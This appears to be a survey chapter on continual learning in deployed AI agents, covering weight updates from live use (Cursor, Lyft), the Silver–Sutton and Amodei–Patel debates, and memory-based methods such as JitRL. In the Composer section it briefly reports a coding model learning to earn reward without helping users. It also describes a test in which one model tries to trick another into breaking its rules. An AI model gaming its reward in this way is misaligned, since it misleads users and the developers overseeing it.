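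The big world hypothesis is hard to deny as a claim about the world as a whole, but a particular job may need only a tiny part of that world. A thermostat with two switching points, for example, is enough for many houses. An argument that applies the hypothesis to a real system has to show that the complexity the system cannot represent affects its reward enough to matter.

### Four kinds of change after release

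Behdin and colleagues try to show this by listing what changes once a system is in use:

- *Changes the agent causes.* A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like, so its later suggestions meet different preferences.
- *Changes from outside.* Seasons pass, hardware ages, markets move and new regulations take effect, whatever the agent does.
- *Changing goals.* A household may decide that saving energy now matters more than comfort. The house responds as before, but the reward is different.
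- *New situations.* The agent meets sequences of events that no finite training phase covered, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible.

The argument for continued learning applies to *measurable deployment*, not to every system. In measurable deployment, an agent is too limited to reach an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. No policy within its reach is best for every history, and it can use the reward to judge how well it is doing. An agent that ignores the reward performs worse than it could, so the best agent keeps learning. Two examples are Cursor's code completion and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders, both of which update their policies in use.

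A fixed policy can handle any change that it can observe and that its training covered. The Madrid heating policy, for example, responded to ordinary weather without changing its weights. The list therefore supports continued learning most strongly for changes that the policy cannot observe or that its training did not cover, such as a worn valve or a new preference that nobody has entered into the system.

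The paper's own experiment tests an invisible change of this kind. A motor has to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there while friction at the joint steadily increases, as if the joint were rusting. The agent sees the rod's position and speed but not the friction. One version learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, using a relative of Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1. The researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved copies without updates. The later copies did as well as the version that kept learning in the test without rust, but fell behind in the test with rust because they had never learned to push hard enough. Thirty repetitions showed the same trend.

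This experiment clearly shows that a frozen policy can fail as a machine gradually wears. The researchers chose how quickly the joint rusted and tried only one interval between copies, so the experiment does not show how often an engineer would have to replace the policy in a real machine.

The learners that engineers have also fall short of the best agent. Because no available policy is perfect, some sequence of updates would do better than making no updates, but a given learning rule may not find that sequence. The Indiana controller's nightly updates, for example, brought no clear advantage over a fixed model. Behdin and colleagues argue convincingly that a trustworthy reward has value after release, but how much of that value a system gains depends on how noisy the reward is and how well the system learns from it.

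### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more ambitious case for continued learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that language models have nearly used up the human-written material that could still improve them, and that imitation cannot teach a system what no person knows yet. Silver was the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and he and Sutton call for something like AlphaZero's self-generated practice in the open world. They predict that agents will differ from present systems in four ways.

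Silver and Sutton predict that agents will live in *streams* of experience. When their essay appeared, an assistant typically answered a request and carried little or nothing over to the next one. They describe a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months and learns which advice helps. Some of its steps might bring no immediate benefit, or even a small loss, but help much later.

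Agents' *actions and observations* will be grounded in the environment. Besides exchanging text with people, agents will run code, operate ordinary computer programs, read sensors and control laboratory equipment.

Their rewards will also be grounded, meaning they measure consequences. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, an agent that learns from those ratings cannot discover a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. A rating from someone who has eaten the cake is a grounded reward. To keep users in charge of the goal, Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that selects which signals count towards the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture when the user reports being dissatisfied.

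Finally, agents will *plan* using their own model of the world. The health assistant would predict how a recommendation will affect the user's heart rate, compare the prediction with what happens, and correct the model. Silver and Sutton think this would let agents escape errors in human thought. A system that had learned to reason only from the experts of an earlier age would repeat their mistakes until it could run experiments.

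Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that an agent may adapt to experience by any means, such as updating a network's weights or adapting in context. Their vision therefore does not require weights to change in use, and most of it does not require learning after release. Developers already use grounded rewards before release when they run a model's code against tests, and Cursor's simulated sessions include realistic actions. Only the long streams of experience are hard to move into training, because nobody can easily simulate two years of a particular person's life.

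The essay's main evidence has the same limitation. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more using software that checks every step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that a system can learn beyond its human examples. But a proof checker, like a board game, gives instant and exact feedback and allows unlimited attempts. A health assistant would wait months for an ambiguous result from one patient.

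Silver and Sutton expect continued learning to add some risks and reduce others. An agent that pursues long-term goals by itself gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. But an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and adjust, or work around failed hardware that a fixed system would not recognise as broken. They add that a badly chosen reward could often be corrected gradually, although they see no guarantee of perfect alignment.

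### Oak Lab's plan for learning in the weights

Sutton takes a stricter position in the Sequoia Capital interview, arguing that a language model formed its concepts while its weights were changing and that this process should continue for as long as the model is in use. When an interviewer suggested that assistants do learn, since they remember facts about their users and adapt in context, he answered that their weights never change. Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto with Javed, his former student, and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

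Javed is more accommodating about context and accepts that some knowledge can stay in the text a model is reading, but he thinks deeper changes require changing the weights. His example is people who lose *proprioception*, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a sense they had relied on all their lives. The example illustrates his view, but it cannot show that a language model would need new weights to make a similarly deep change.

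Both founders distrust hand-written simulators because somebody has to notice and fix each difference from reality, as the Madrid team had to do. Javed would have the agent learn its own simulator from experience, so that it corrects its wrong predictions without an engineer. He does not object to training of any length before release, and says the disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

Current methods are not ready for deployed systems to keep learning. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked whether the obstacle was technical or just a matter of infrastructure and privacy, Javed blamed the algorithms. An update based on one person's experience can damage much of what a network already knows. Cursor avoids this problem by pooling data from many users before each update, but most agents have only a single stream of experience. A user who wants to teach a personal version of a model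 something specific also has to compete with everyone else's data.

Oak Lab's first remedy is to give every weight its own learned step size. The opening example, which compared a step size of 0.1 with a shrinking one, shows why this could help. A large step is useful when errors keep pointing in the same direction, because that suggests a real change, and a small one is better when errors only fluctuate. With separate step sizes, the system could learn something new by changing a few weights quickly and leaving the rest nearly untouched. The second remedy is to keep adding new random units, which should preserve the network's plasticity. The abstract of Sutton's 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, describes a design in which every component learns continually, including those that form abstractions and plan with them.

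This is still a plan, but it would be self-improvement in the strong sense, because the system would keep changing how it learns. Sutton hopes to combine the two remedies within a couple of years. Javed expects that developers would have to train models from scratch to use them, and that results would get worse before they got better. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that another goal is to run such an agent on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that, with present memory chips, just storing the trillion weights they have in mind would probably take more power than that.

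### The case for stopping, retraining or using context

A checkers program that plays perfectly cannot raise its win rate by learning more, and Behdin and colleagues agree. But they caution that a task that looks stable may not be, and point to factory robots that repeat one movement while their joints wear and their accuracy drifts. Such drift matters only when it exceeds what the job can tolerate. They allow in a footnote that an agent could count as having stopped learning if it stays close enough to a fixed policy, since real deployments accept a range of competent performance. An owner who is content with that range has little reason to pay for further learning.

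Where the drift does matter, a developer can retrain. Suppose a fixed policy loses a further £d in value each day after an update, retraining restores it fully, and each retraining costs £c, including the testing. If the developer retrains every T days, the average daily cost is:

c / T + dT / 2

This is lowest when T = √(2c / d). With a cost of £200 per retraining and a drift of £1 a day, the best interval is 20 days. If better tools cut the cost to £2, the interval falls to 2 days. With a cost of £200 and a drift of only a penny a day, it rises to 200 days. The interval shrinks towards continual learning as updates become nearly free, and never updating is right when nothing drifts. Most real cases lie between these extremes, so deciding whether a system should keep learning often means deciding how frequently to update it.

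Behdin and colleagues largely grant this. They describe periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but still object that people usually decide when to retrain and what to change. An agent that decided for itself could respond to things its operators had not noticed, which would matter most in places that people understand poorly, such as another planet. For ordinary products, developers often keep control over updates deliberately, because they can test a fixed policy at length before release, whereas a changing policy needs continual testing. The researchers reply that a fixed policy is not safe either, because it performs worse as its surroundings change. That is true, but they also advise practitioners to keep fallback policies ready in case the learner misbehaves.

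They also accept that the reward may be missing. A robot vacuum cleaner has many instruments around it in the factory but gets very little feedback in a home, and a failing sensor could cause it to learn the wrong behavior. Their position covers only systems with a reward signal people can trust. That restriction is bigger than it seems, because clicks and accepted suggestions are easy to collect but do not always measure what a user needed.

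For language models, the leading alternative is to leave the weights fixed and rely on broad training plus a long context. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends this approach in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). He argues that training on a wide range of tasks gives a model general skills, and that it can learn the details of a job by reading. A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code and start work. He says that users of Anthropic's coding agent seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. He describes learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning on the job, but thinks that broad training and learning in context may together be enough to get all or most of the way to systems as capable as a "country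 of geniuses in a data center".

Amodei's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that programming is an unusually favourable case because the code itself records what earlier workers learned. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and much of what they learn is not written down. When he asks a language model to choose the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he cannot coach it to improve over time as he could a person. Amodei answered that a model with full use of a computer could study past edits, read viewers' comments and ask questions. This would recover some of the missing knowledge, but only what can be inferred from existing records or what people can put into words.

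People also disagree about whether a context can hold enough. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful material each working day, a context of a million tokens is full after 33 working days, and six months would need nearly four million. Patel said that context lengths had grown little for about two years and that models become less reliable when the text is very long. Amodei regards both as engineering problems, and says reliability falls because models are trained on shorter texts than they later have to read. An agent can make the context last much longer by keeping notes on what it learned and discarding the day's transcript, but then it has to judge correctly what will matter later. Behdin and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a limited context can support exploration and credit assignment over a long deployment.

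Amodei said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He claims, however, that most of the economic value could arrive without it. Sutton would reply that reading more text is no substitute for forming new concepts, but the essay he wrote with Silver counts adaptation in context as learning from experience. Patel proposed comparing the options in practice by asking when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI after working with each for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

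## Updating a model's weights from real use

A few companies already update a model's weights in a loop while people are using it. The developer deploys a checkpoint, records what users do with its output, and turns those records into rewards. The developer then trains the model on these rewards and tests the new checkpoint for *regressions*, which are things it does worse than the old one. If the new checkpoint passes, it replaces the old one, and the developer collects data from its use for the next round. Users still work with a fixed checkpoint, but it may be only a few hours old.

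### Cursor Tab

One such loop runs in Cursor, the code editor whose developers trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build in November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company, but kept the software that runs its agents. The editor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next change each time they type a character or move the cursor, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing Tab.

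Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) compares two approaches. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate small model to score each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead used a policy gradient to train the Tab model itself not to make bad suggestions.

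In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. Showing a suggestion beats silence only when p is above 25 per cent. A company that preferred a threshold of 40 per cent could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. The model isn't given p, so it has to learn to judge from the code whether a suggestion is likely to be accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

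When the model shows nothing, it gets a reward of 0 whether or not the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion, so it can learn what programmers accept only by making suggestions, including uncertain ones.

The policy gradient needs on-policy data, and Cursor gets it by releasing each new checkpoint to users. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Behdin and colleagues point out that Cursor needs fresh data because of the learning rule it chose, but that the short cycle also helps the model keep up with new software libraries and changing habits.

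The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept 38.4 per cent of the new model's 79, which is again about 30. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49, so the gain was mostly in fewer interruptions. Cursor measured this on its own product, and the comparison does not show how well the model would have done after more training on old records.

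### Composer's live training

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly in simulation, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. A model that imitates users will make errors, which training on live sessions avoids.

Each round begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. The editor records how people respond, and the company's data systems turn the responses into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. The company runs the new checkpoint through a series of tests, including CursorBench, and deploys it if it shows no significant regression. A round takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

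In 2026 Cursor reported A/B tests of Composer 1.5, in which different users receive different versions at the same time. The users had let the editor choose a model for them. The company gives these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements in edits and replies are small but plausible for adjustments to a model that already worked. However, the company measured its own product and published the results without starting rates or uncertainty ranges. Because the rewards come from users' responses, behavior that earns reward could also raise these measures, and Composer sometimes learned to earn reward without helping users. An independent check of the code's quality would be stronger evidence.

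Jackson and colleagues say that rewards from live use are noisy even when the data are fresh, so each update needs a large batch. By a rough calculation, a developer needs around 20,000 edits from each of two versions to distinguish a 50 per cent persistence rate from a 51 per cent one with reasonable confidence. A popular editor can collect that many quickly.

### Lyft's driver matching

The American ride-hailing company Lyft updates a much simpler learner far more often. Every few seconds, its software pairs waiting riders with available drivers. Always sending the nearest driver can make a shortage of drivers worse, because the nearest one may be far away and the long drive to the rider leaves even fewer drivers free. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement that Lyft introduced in 2021, which also accounts for where each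 trip will leave the driver.

They treat each driver as an agent. The state includes the driver's location, the time, and local supply and demand. The reward is the fare, or zero while the driver waits. The value of a state, V(s), is what an average driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that state is $225. The software scores a possible trip by how much it would add to the driver's expected earnings:

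Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the destination. With no cancellations or discounting, a $20 trip from Oakland to a district with a value of $240 scores 20 + 240 − 225 = 35. A $25 trip to a district with a value of $205 scores 5. The software chooses the set of pairings with the highest total score, so it may favour the cheaper trip.

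After each match, it also corrects its estimate for the starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s)]

With a step size α of 0.1, the $20 trip raises Oakland's value from $225 to $228.50. This update is like the Q-learning update without the search for the best next action, so it estimates what a place is worth under Lyft's current matching rule. Each four-second interval without a ride lowers the estimate slightly.

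Some places have too few trips for reliable estimates, so Lyft builds each value from shared components, such as map squares, times of day and types of vehicle. Data from nearby streets can then improve the estimate for a quiet one. The team judged a neural network, which could also have done this, too opaque for such a critical service. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, the values rose above the previous week's, then returned to similar levels a few days later.

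Lyft tested the new algorithm with a *switchback* experiment, turning it on and off for everyone in a region. An ordinary A/B test would have given misleading results because all riders share the same drivers. If the new algorithm served half the riders, it would also move drivers to better places for the other half. The algorithm's effects took two or three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours, and the full experiment took a month.

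The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13 per cent, cancellations by riders fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Lyft's experiment is better evidence than Cursor's comparisons because it covered a whole market and measured service directly. However, it compared the new algorithm with the old matching method, which had no learned driver values. Earlier ride-hailing systems had learned these values from stored data and then left them unchanged for perhaps a week. Lyft did not report a comparison with a system like that, so the $30 million includes the benefits of both planning ahead and learning continually.

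### Training on lessons from written feedback

An agent often receives feedback as text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, which is harder to turn into numbers than fares or key presses. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a way to train on such text without a reward. The model reads records of its own attempts one at a time and adds general lessons to a list. Training then transfers the lessons into its weights.

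The transfer uses two copies of the model. The *teacher* has fixed weights and can read the lessons, while the *student* cannot read them. The student writes a reply to a saved situation, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's by reducing:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum is over possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose there is a hole to the left of a game character. The student assigns "left" and "right" equal probabilities, while the teacher, which has been given a lesson about holes, assigns them 10 and 90 per cent. D is then about 0.51, and it is zero only when the two assign the same probabilities. The student eventually behaves much as if it had been given the lessons. The student writes only one reply to each saved situation, so the developer does not need access to the user's computer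 during training.

The team tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on small text games without giving them the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The table shows the share of new puzzles that two of the models solved, first with the material in context and then after training it into the weights.

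| Game and model | Material | In context (%) | In the weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | None | 7.5 | – |
| | Full game records | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| | Lessons from the games | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | None | 7.3 | – |
| | Lessons from a 4-billion-weight model | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| | The model's own lessons | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Training on full records produced almost no improvement, so summarising the experience was essential. The smaller model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because it could not carry out the larger model's strategies. Further rounds brought more gains, and by the third round the 1.7-billion-weight model's replies in Frozen Lake were about 30 per cent shorter.

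The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it is far from ordinary use. The model still failed most puzzles on a nine-square lake, even though each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 game samples. The games also returned an immediate, accurate description of every move, which users seldom provide.

### Reusing each experience

GRPO cannot compare attempts when a real request allows only one. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for continual learning as a service, addresses this by training on each attempt several times. The system works behind an ordinary chat interface. It keeps recent conversations and their scores in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draws training batches from it. Training changes only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, and the system loads each new version into the running model.

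They tested the system with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The model had to follow several rules while a second model tried to trick it into breaking one. The second model could send up to three messages in each scenario and adjusted its approach after each attempt. A program then checked whether Qwen3-8B had followed the rules. The 100 scenarios came in five batches of 20.

| Method | Success on batches not yet seen (%) | Success on all batches at the end (%) |
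|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback kept in context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are policy gradient methods that can work with single attempts. Self-distillation is close to Microsoft's method, since a teacher copy of the model is given the checker's feedback and the model learns to answer more like the teacher. The last column includes scenarios the system had already trained on, so the results on unseen batches are a fairer measure of how much it learned. Self-distillation still did far better than the other methods on unseen batches.

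Replay helped up to a point. With REINFORCE++, the final success rate was 31.2 per cent when the system discarded records after one update and 43.9 per cent when it kept them for up to 25. When it kept them for up to 50, training collapsed because the model had changed too much since producing the older records, although self-distillation still worked at that limit.

Fallah and colleagues found suitable settings by trying many values, and the results depended heavily on the step size and on how long the system kept its records. A live service can't replay its history to find the best settings. They also tested the system on only one task, which had an automatic checker, and they describe it as a prototype.

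### Practising after a single piece of feedback

Replay cannot reveal a better approach that the agent never tried. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a solution called *self-rewarded exploration*. The agent does the user's task once and receives one response. It later practises the same task in private copies of the original files when the computer is free.

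The method works as follows:

- The system saves the state of the workspace before the agent starts.
- After the user responds, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of that workspace, without seeing the response.
- A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the first attempt and the user's response, and writes a marking scheme.
- The frozen model marks each new attempt three times and takes the median score.
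- Training compares the seven scores with one another, much as GRPO does, and updates the agent's weights.

The user's score influences the marking scheme, but training does not compare it with the model's scores, because the model tends to mark more generously than the user. Suppose the model would give 0.8 to an attempt that the user scored at 0.6. If training compared the two kinds of score, that attempt would look worse than seven others of the same quality that the model had scored, and the agent would learn to avoid what it did in that attempt.

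A generous marker does no harm if it adds the same amount to every score. Only the remaining error, which varies between attempts, matters. If that error never exceeds ε, choosing the attempt with the highest mark loses at most 2ε, because the marker might underrate the best attempt by ε and overrate a worse one by ε. If the best of seven attempts is expected to be 0.2 better than a single attempt, choosing by these marks is sure to help on average when the error stays below 0.1. Training uses all seven attempts instead of picking one, but Tan and colleagues prove a similar limit on how far marking errors can distort the update.

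They also built a test set of 4,200 office and AI research tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets and running scripts on experimental data. Of these, 3,800 arrived in sequence, and the rest served as a final test. The main agent was Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model with about 4 billion effective weights. While the agent was learning, the team measured its average gain over a frozen copy, in points out of 100.

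| Measure | Learning from the single attempt | Self-rewarded exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Gain during research tasks | +5.63 | +10.66 |
| Gain during office tasks | −0.44 | +4.54 |
| Final score on new research tasks (frozen copy: 21.30) | 36.95 | 41.22 |
| Final score on new office tasks (frozen copy: 40.24) | 44.54 | 46.81 |

In office work, learning from single attempts eventually produced a better agent, but users would have been slightly better off with the frozen agent during the sequence. Self-rewarded exploration helped during both sequences. It also barely changed the agent's average on seven general tests, which was 52.91 before the office tasks and 52.87 after. Doubling the number of updates from single attempts, to match the training computation, did not close the gap on research tasks, which suggests that the extra attempts in exploration provided useful information. Self-rewarded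 exploration also gave the best final results with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights.

In this study, a model with a detailed marking scheme simulated the users, who gave feedback after every task in the main experiment. Tan and colleagues describe this feedback as idealised and leave tests in real workplaces to future work. The method also requires an environment that the system can copy. An agent can safely redo a spreadsheet seven times, but it cannot send one customer seven versions of an email to see which works.

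### Obstacles in real products

Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer jobs to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result. If Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, feedback that arrives a day later is about a version it has already replaced four or five times. The company would have to update the model less often or train it on old data.

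Lyft avoids much of this delay by using the estimated value of the driver's destination in place of money the driver has yet to earn. Behdin and colleagues suggest that other agents could use changes in estimated value in the same way when rewards arrive too late. But this requires a good estimate, which is harder to obtain for a half-finished program than for a driver's position in a city.

Privacy is another difficulty because records of real work can contain confidential code or personal documents. Microsoft's method does not need access to a user's computer during training, but it still needs the records. If training puts private material into a shared model, the model might reproduce some of it for other users. Removing one person's influence from the weights is much harder than deleting a file. A user who runs a small model on their own computer, as Tan and colleagues envisage, can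 keep the records there.

But a personal model has much less data to learn from. At 50 edits a day, one programmer would take 400 days to produce the 20,000 edits in the earlier calculation, and that covers only one of the two versions. A shared model can learn from many people's data, but it may learn an average preference that suits some of them badly. Cursor is exploring a compromise, which is to adapt Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work.

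Personal models also need more memory and computation. At two bytes per weight, a separate copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes for each user. An adapter with 1 per cent as many weights takes 160 megabytes, and many users can share the main model. Fallah and colleagues used one of their two graphics processors to answer requests and the other to train. Updates took 5 to 10 seconds and each scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so training did not hold up the conversations. Self-rewarded exploration needs seven extra attempts and 21 rounds of marking for every task that the user requests.

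### Live updates at the leading laboratories

There is no public evidence that a leading laboratory updates a general-purpose model's weights from live use every few hours. When Cursor described its Tab model in 2025, most other providers trained on fixed datasets and released new models every few months. In February 2026, Amodei still described continual learning as a problem Anthropic was trying to solve.

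SpaceX is in the best position to try it because it now owns a widely used product, a working update loop and a general model. It completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. A month earlier, its AI division had released Grok 4.5, which *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes as the division's first model trained with Cursor. That collaboration does not show that Grok learns from live use.

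Other developers may have only some of these. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports a deal that keeps OpenAI's models available in the editor. SpaceX can see how programmers respond to those models there, but OpenAI controls the models' weights. A general model also needs rewards for a much wider range of work. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a reasonable sign of its quality, but a patient's satisfaction with medical advice is a much weaker sign that the advice was right.

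## Learning in use without changing the weights, and how much is learned

An agent can get better at its job without any change to its model's weights. The program around the model saves information from each task and reuses it in later ones. This requires no training hardware, and the owner can usually read and delete what the agent has stored. It is harder to tell whether such an agent has learned anything, because a capable model often does well on a new task without memory.

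### Transcripts, notes and retrieved episodes

The simplest method is to keep the whole session in the context. If a coding agent discovers, after several failures, that a project's tests run only from a certain folder, the model can still find that fact when it starts on the next bug. The agent loses nothing until the context is full, but the model has to process a longer text at every step, and the useful line may be among thousands of lines of error messages.

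The agent can instead write a short note about the folder or save a *skill*, a reusable procedure such as a script that runs the tests correctly. Both take far less space than a transcript. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an early agent with this kind of memory. In ScienceWorld, a text-based world with tasks such as growing a plant, the agent improved over repeated trials and beat Reflexion, an agent that writes reflections on its failures, by 23 points. Earlier experience also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

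When an agent has too many records to read at once, the program can retrieve only the relevant ones. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, uses a common technique for this. After each task, the program saves a summary of the problem, the solution and the outcome, and converts it into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the program finds the summaries whose lists are closest to the new task's list and puts them at the start of the prompt.

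Lessons from a similar task can still mislead an agent. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent tested its new skills and stored them separately for each family of tasks. Over 27 sequences in random order, its average score was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory, and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than no learning at all. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reports a related problem with adding tools, skills or specialist agents to a system. Models sometimes failed at tasks they had solved before the additions, and in the worst case performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7 per cent.

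All these methods depend on the model reading about past results and using them to act better. When those results include rewards, researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. In 2016, one group at Berkeley and OpenAI and another at DeepMind trained networks on many small tasks, with past actions and rewards among the inputs. After training, the weights stayed fixed, but the networks could still explore a new task and exploit what they found. In 2022, a DeepMind team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of other agents learning by reinforcement, from their poor early attempts to their good later ones. Given a new task, the transformer continued the pattern and improved from one episode to the next. In meta-learning terms, training was the outer loop, and the inner loop ran inside a network with fixed weights.

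### Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning

A model may read a useful record and still fail to use it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents JitRL, a method that calculates how well each action has worked before and directly changes that action's probability, so it doesn't rely on the model to apply what it reads.

An agent might have to find customer reviews on the administration site of an online shop. It looks under "Catalog", but they are under "Marketing". After each attempt, a language model reads the full record and scores every action from −3 (clearly harmful) to +3 (clearly useful). From these scores, the program calculates each action's discounted return, which also gives the action credit for the steps that followed it. If a click scored 0 and the next two actions scored 1 and 3, a discount factor of 0.9 would give the click a return of 0 +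 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.33.

The program stores the state, the action and the return. The full code of a web page contains too much irrelevant detail for matching, so the state consists only of the page's address and whatever the agent has typed or selected there. Placeholders replace customer numbers and product names in the address, so that the same type of page can match across customers.

When the agent next reaches a page, the program retrieves the most similar records and estimates:

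V(s) = average return of all the retrieved records

Q(s, a) = average return of those in which the agent took action a

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage A has the same purpose as in GRPO, but it is computed from remembered actions instead of a fresh group of answers. Suppose the program retrieves 12 records. The agent clicked "Catalog" in seven of them, with an average return of −0.4, and "Marketing" in five, with an average of 2.0. V is then 0.6, and the advantages are −1.0 for "Catalog" and +1.4 for "Marketing". Dividing both by 1.4, the largest advantage, gives −0.71 and +1.

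A language model's preference for each option is a number called a *logit*, and the option's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. JitRL adds the advantage to the logit z, multiplied by a constant β:

z′ = z + βA

With β at 0.7, the logit for "Catalog" falls from 0.90 to 0.40 and the logit for "Marketing" rises from 0.70 to 1.40. The 12 records are invented, but Li and colleagues report exactly this change in logits for the reviews task. If these were the only two options, the probability of clicking "Marketing" would rise from 45 to 73 per cent.

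An action that appears in none of the retrieved records has no average return, so the program sometimes gives it a value slightly above V. This bonus is larger when there are few records, so the agent explores most where it has the least experience.

Li and colleagues prove that the new logits optimally balance a high expected advantage against a small departure from the model's original probabilities. GRPO strikes a similar balance by penalizing movement away from a reference model. But GRPO changes weights that affect everything the model does, whereas a JitRL record affects the model only in states similar to the one recorded.

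They also prove that the estimates approach the correct values if the memory keeps growing, the agent keeps taking every action and the policy changes more and more slowly. Like the proof for Q-learning, theirs assumes that the environment doesn't change. If the shop moved its reviews to another menu, the agent would keep going to "Marketing" for some time, because old records count as heavily as new ones.

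The main test used WebArena, a set of realistic working websites, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. The agent tried each task five times in a row. By the fifth attempt it succeeded on 51.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 43.0 per cent for an agent that kept full transcripts in its context and 36.3 per cent for one with no memory. On two of the sites, Li and colleagues also gave an agent the same retrieved records as text, which shows how much the change to the logits adds:

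| Use of past records | Success on the shop administration site (%) | Success on the forum site (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| As text in the prompt | 48.4 | 54.6 |
| To change the logits | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from finding the right records, and a further three or four points come from the reinforcement learning step.

Repeating a task five times partly tests whether the agent remembers the answer. When the agent could use only records from other tasks, its success rate on the forum site still rose from 36.4 to 55.0 per cent, but on the code-hosting site it rose only from 37.3 to 38.7 per cent. In the text adventure Zork 1, the agent scored 69 points in its fiftieth game, compared with 25 with full transcripts and 10 with no memory.

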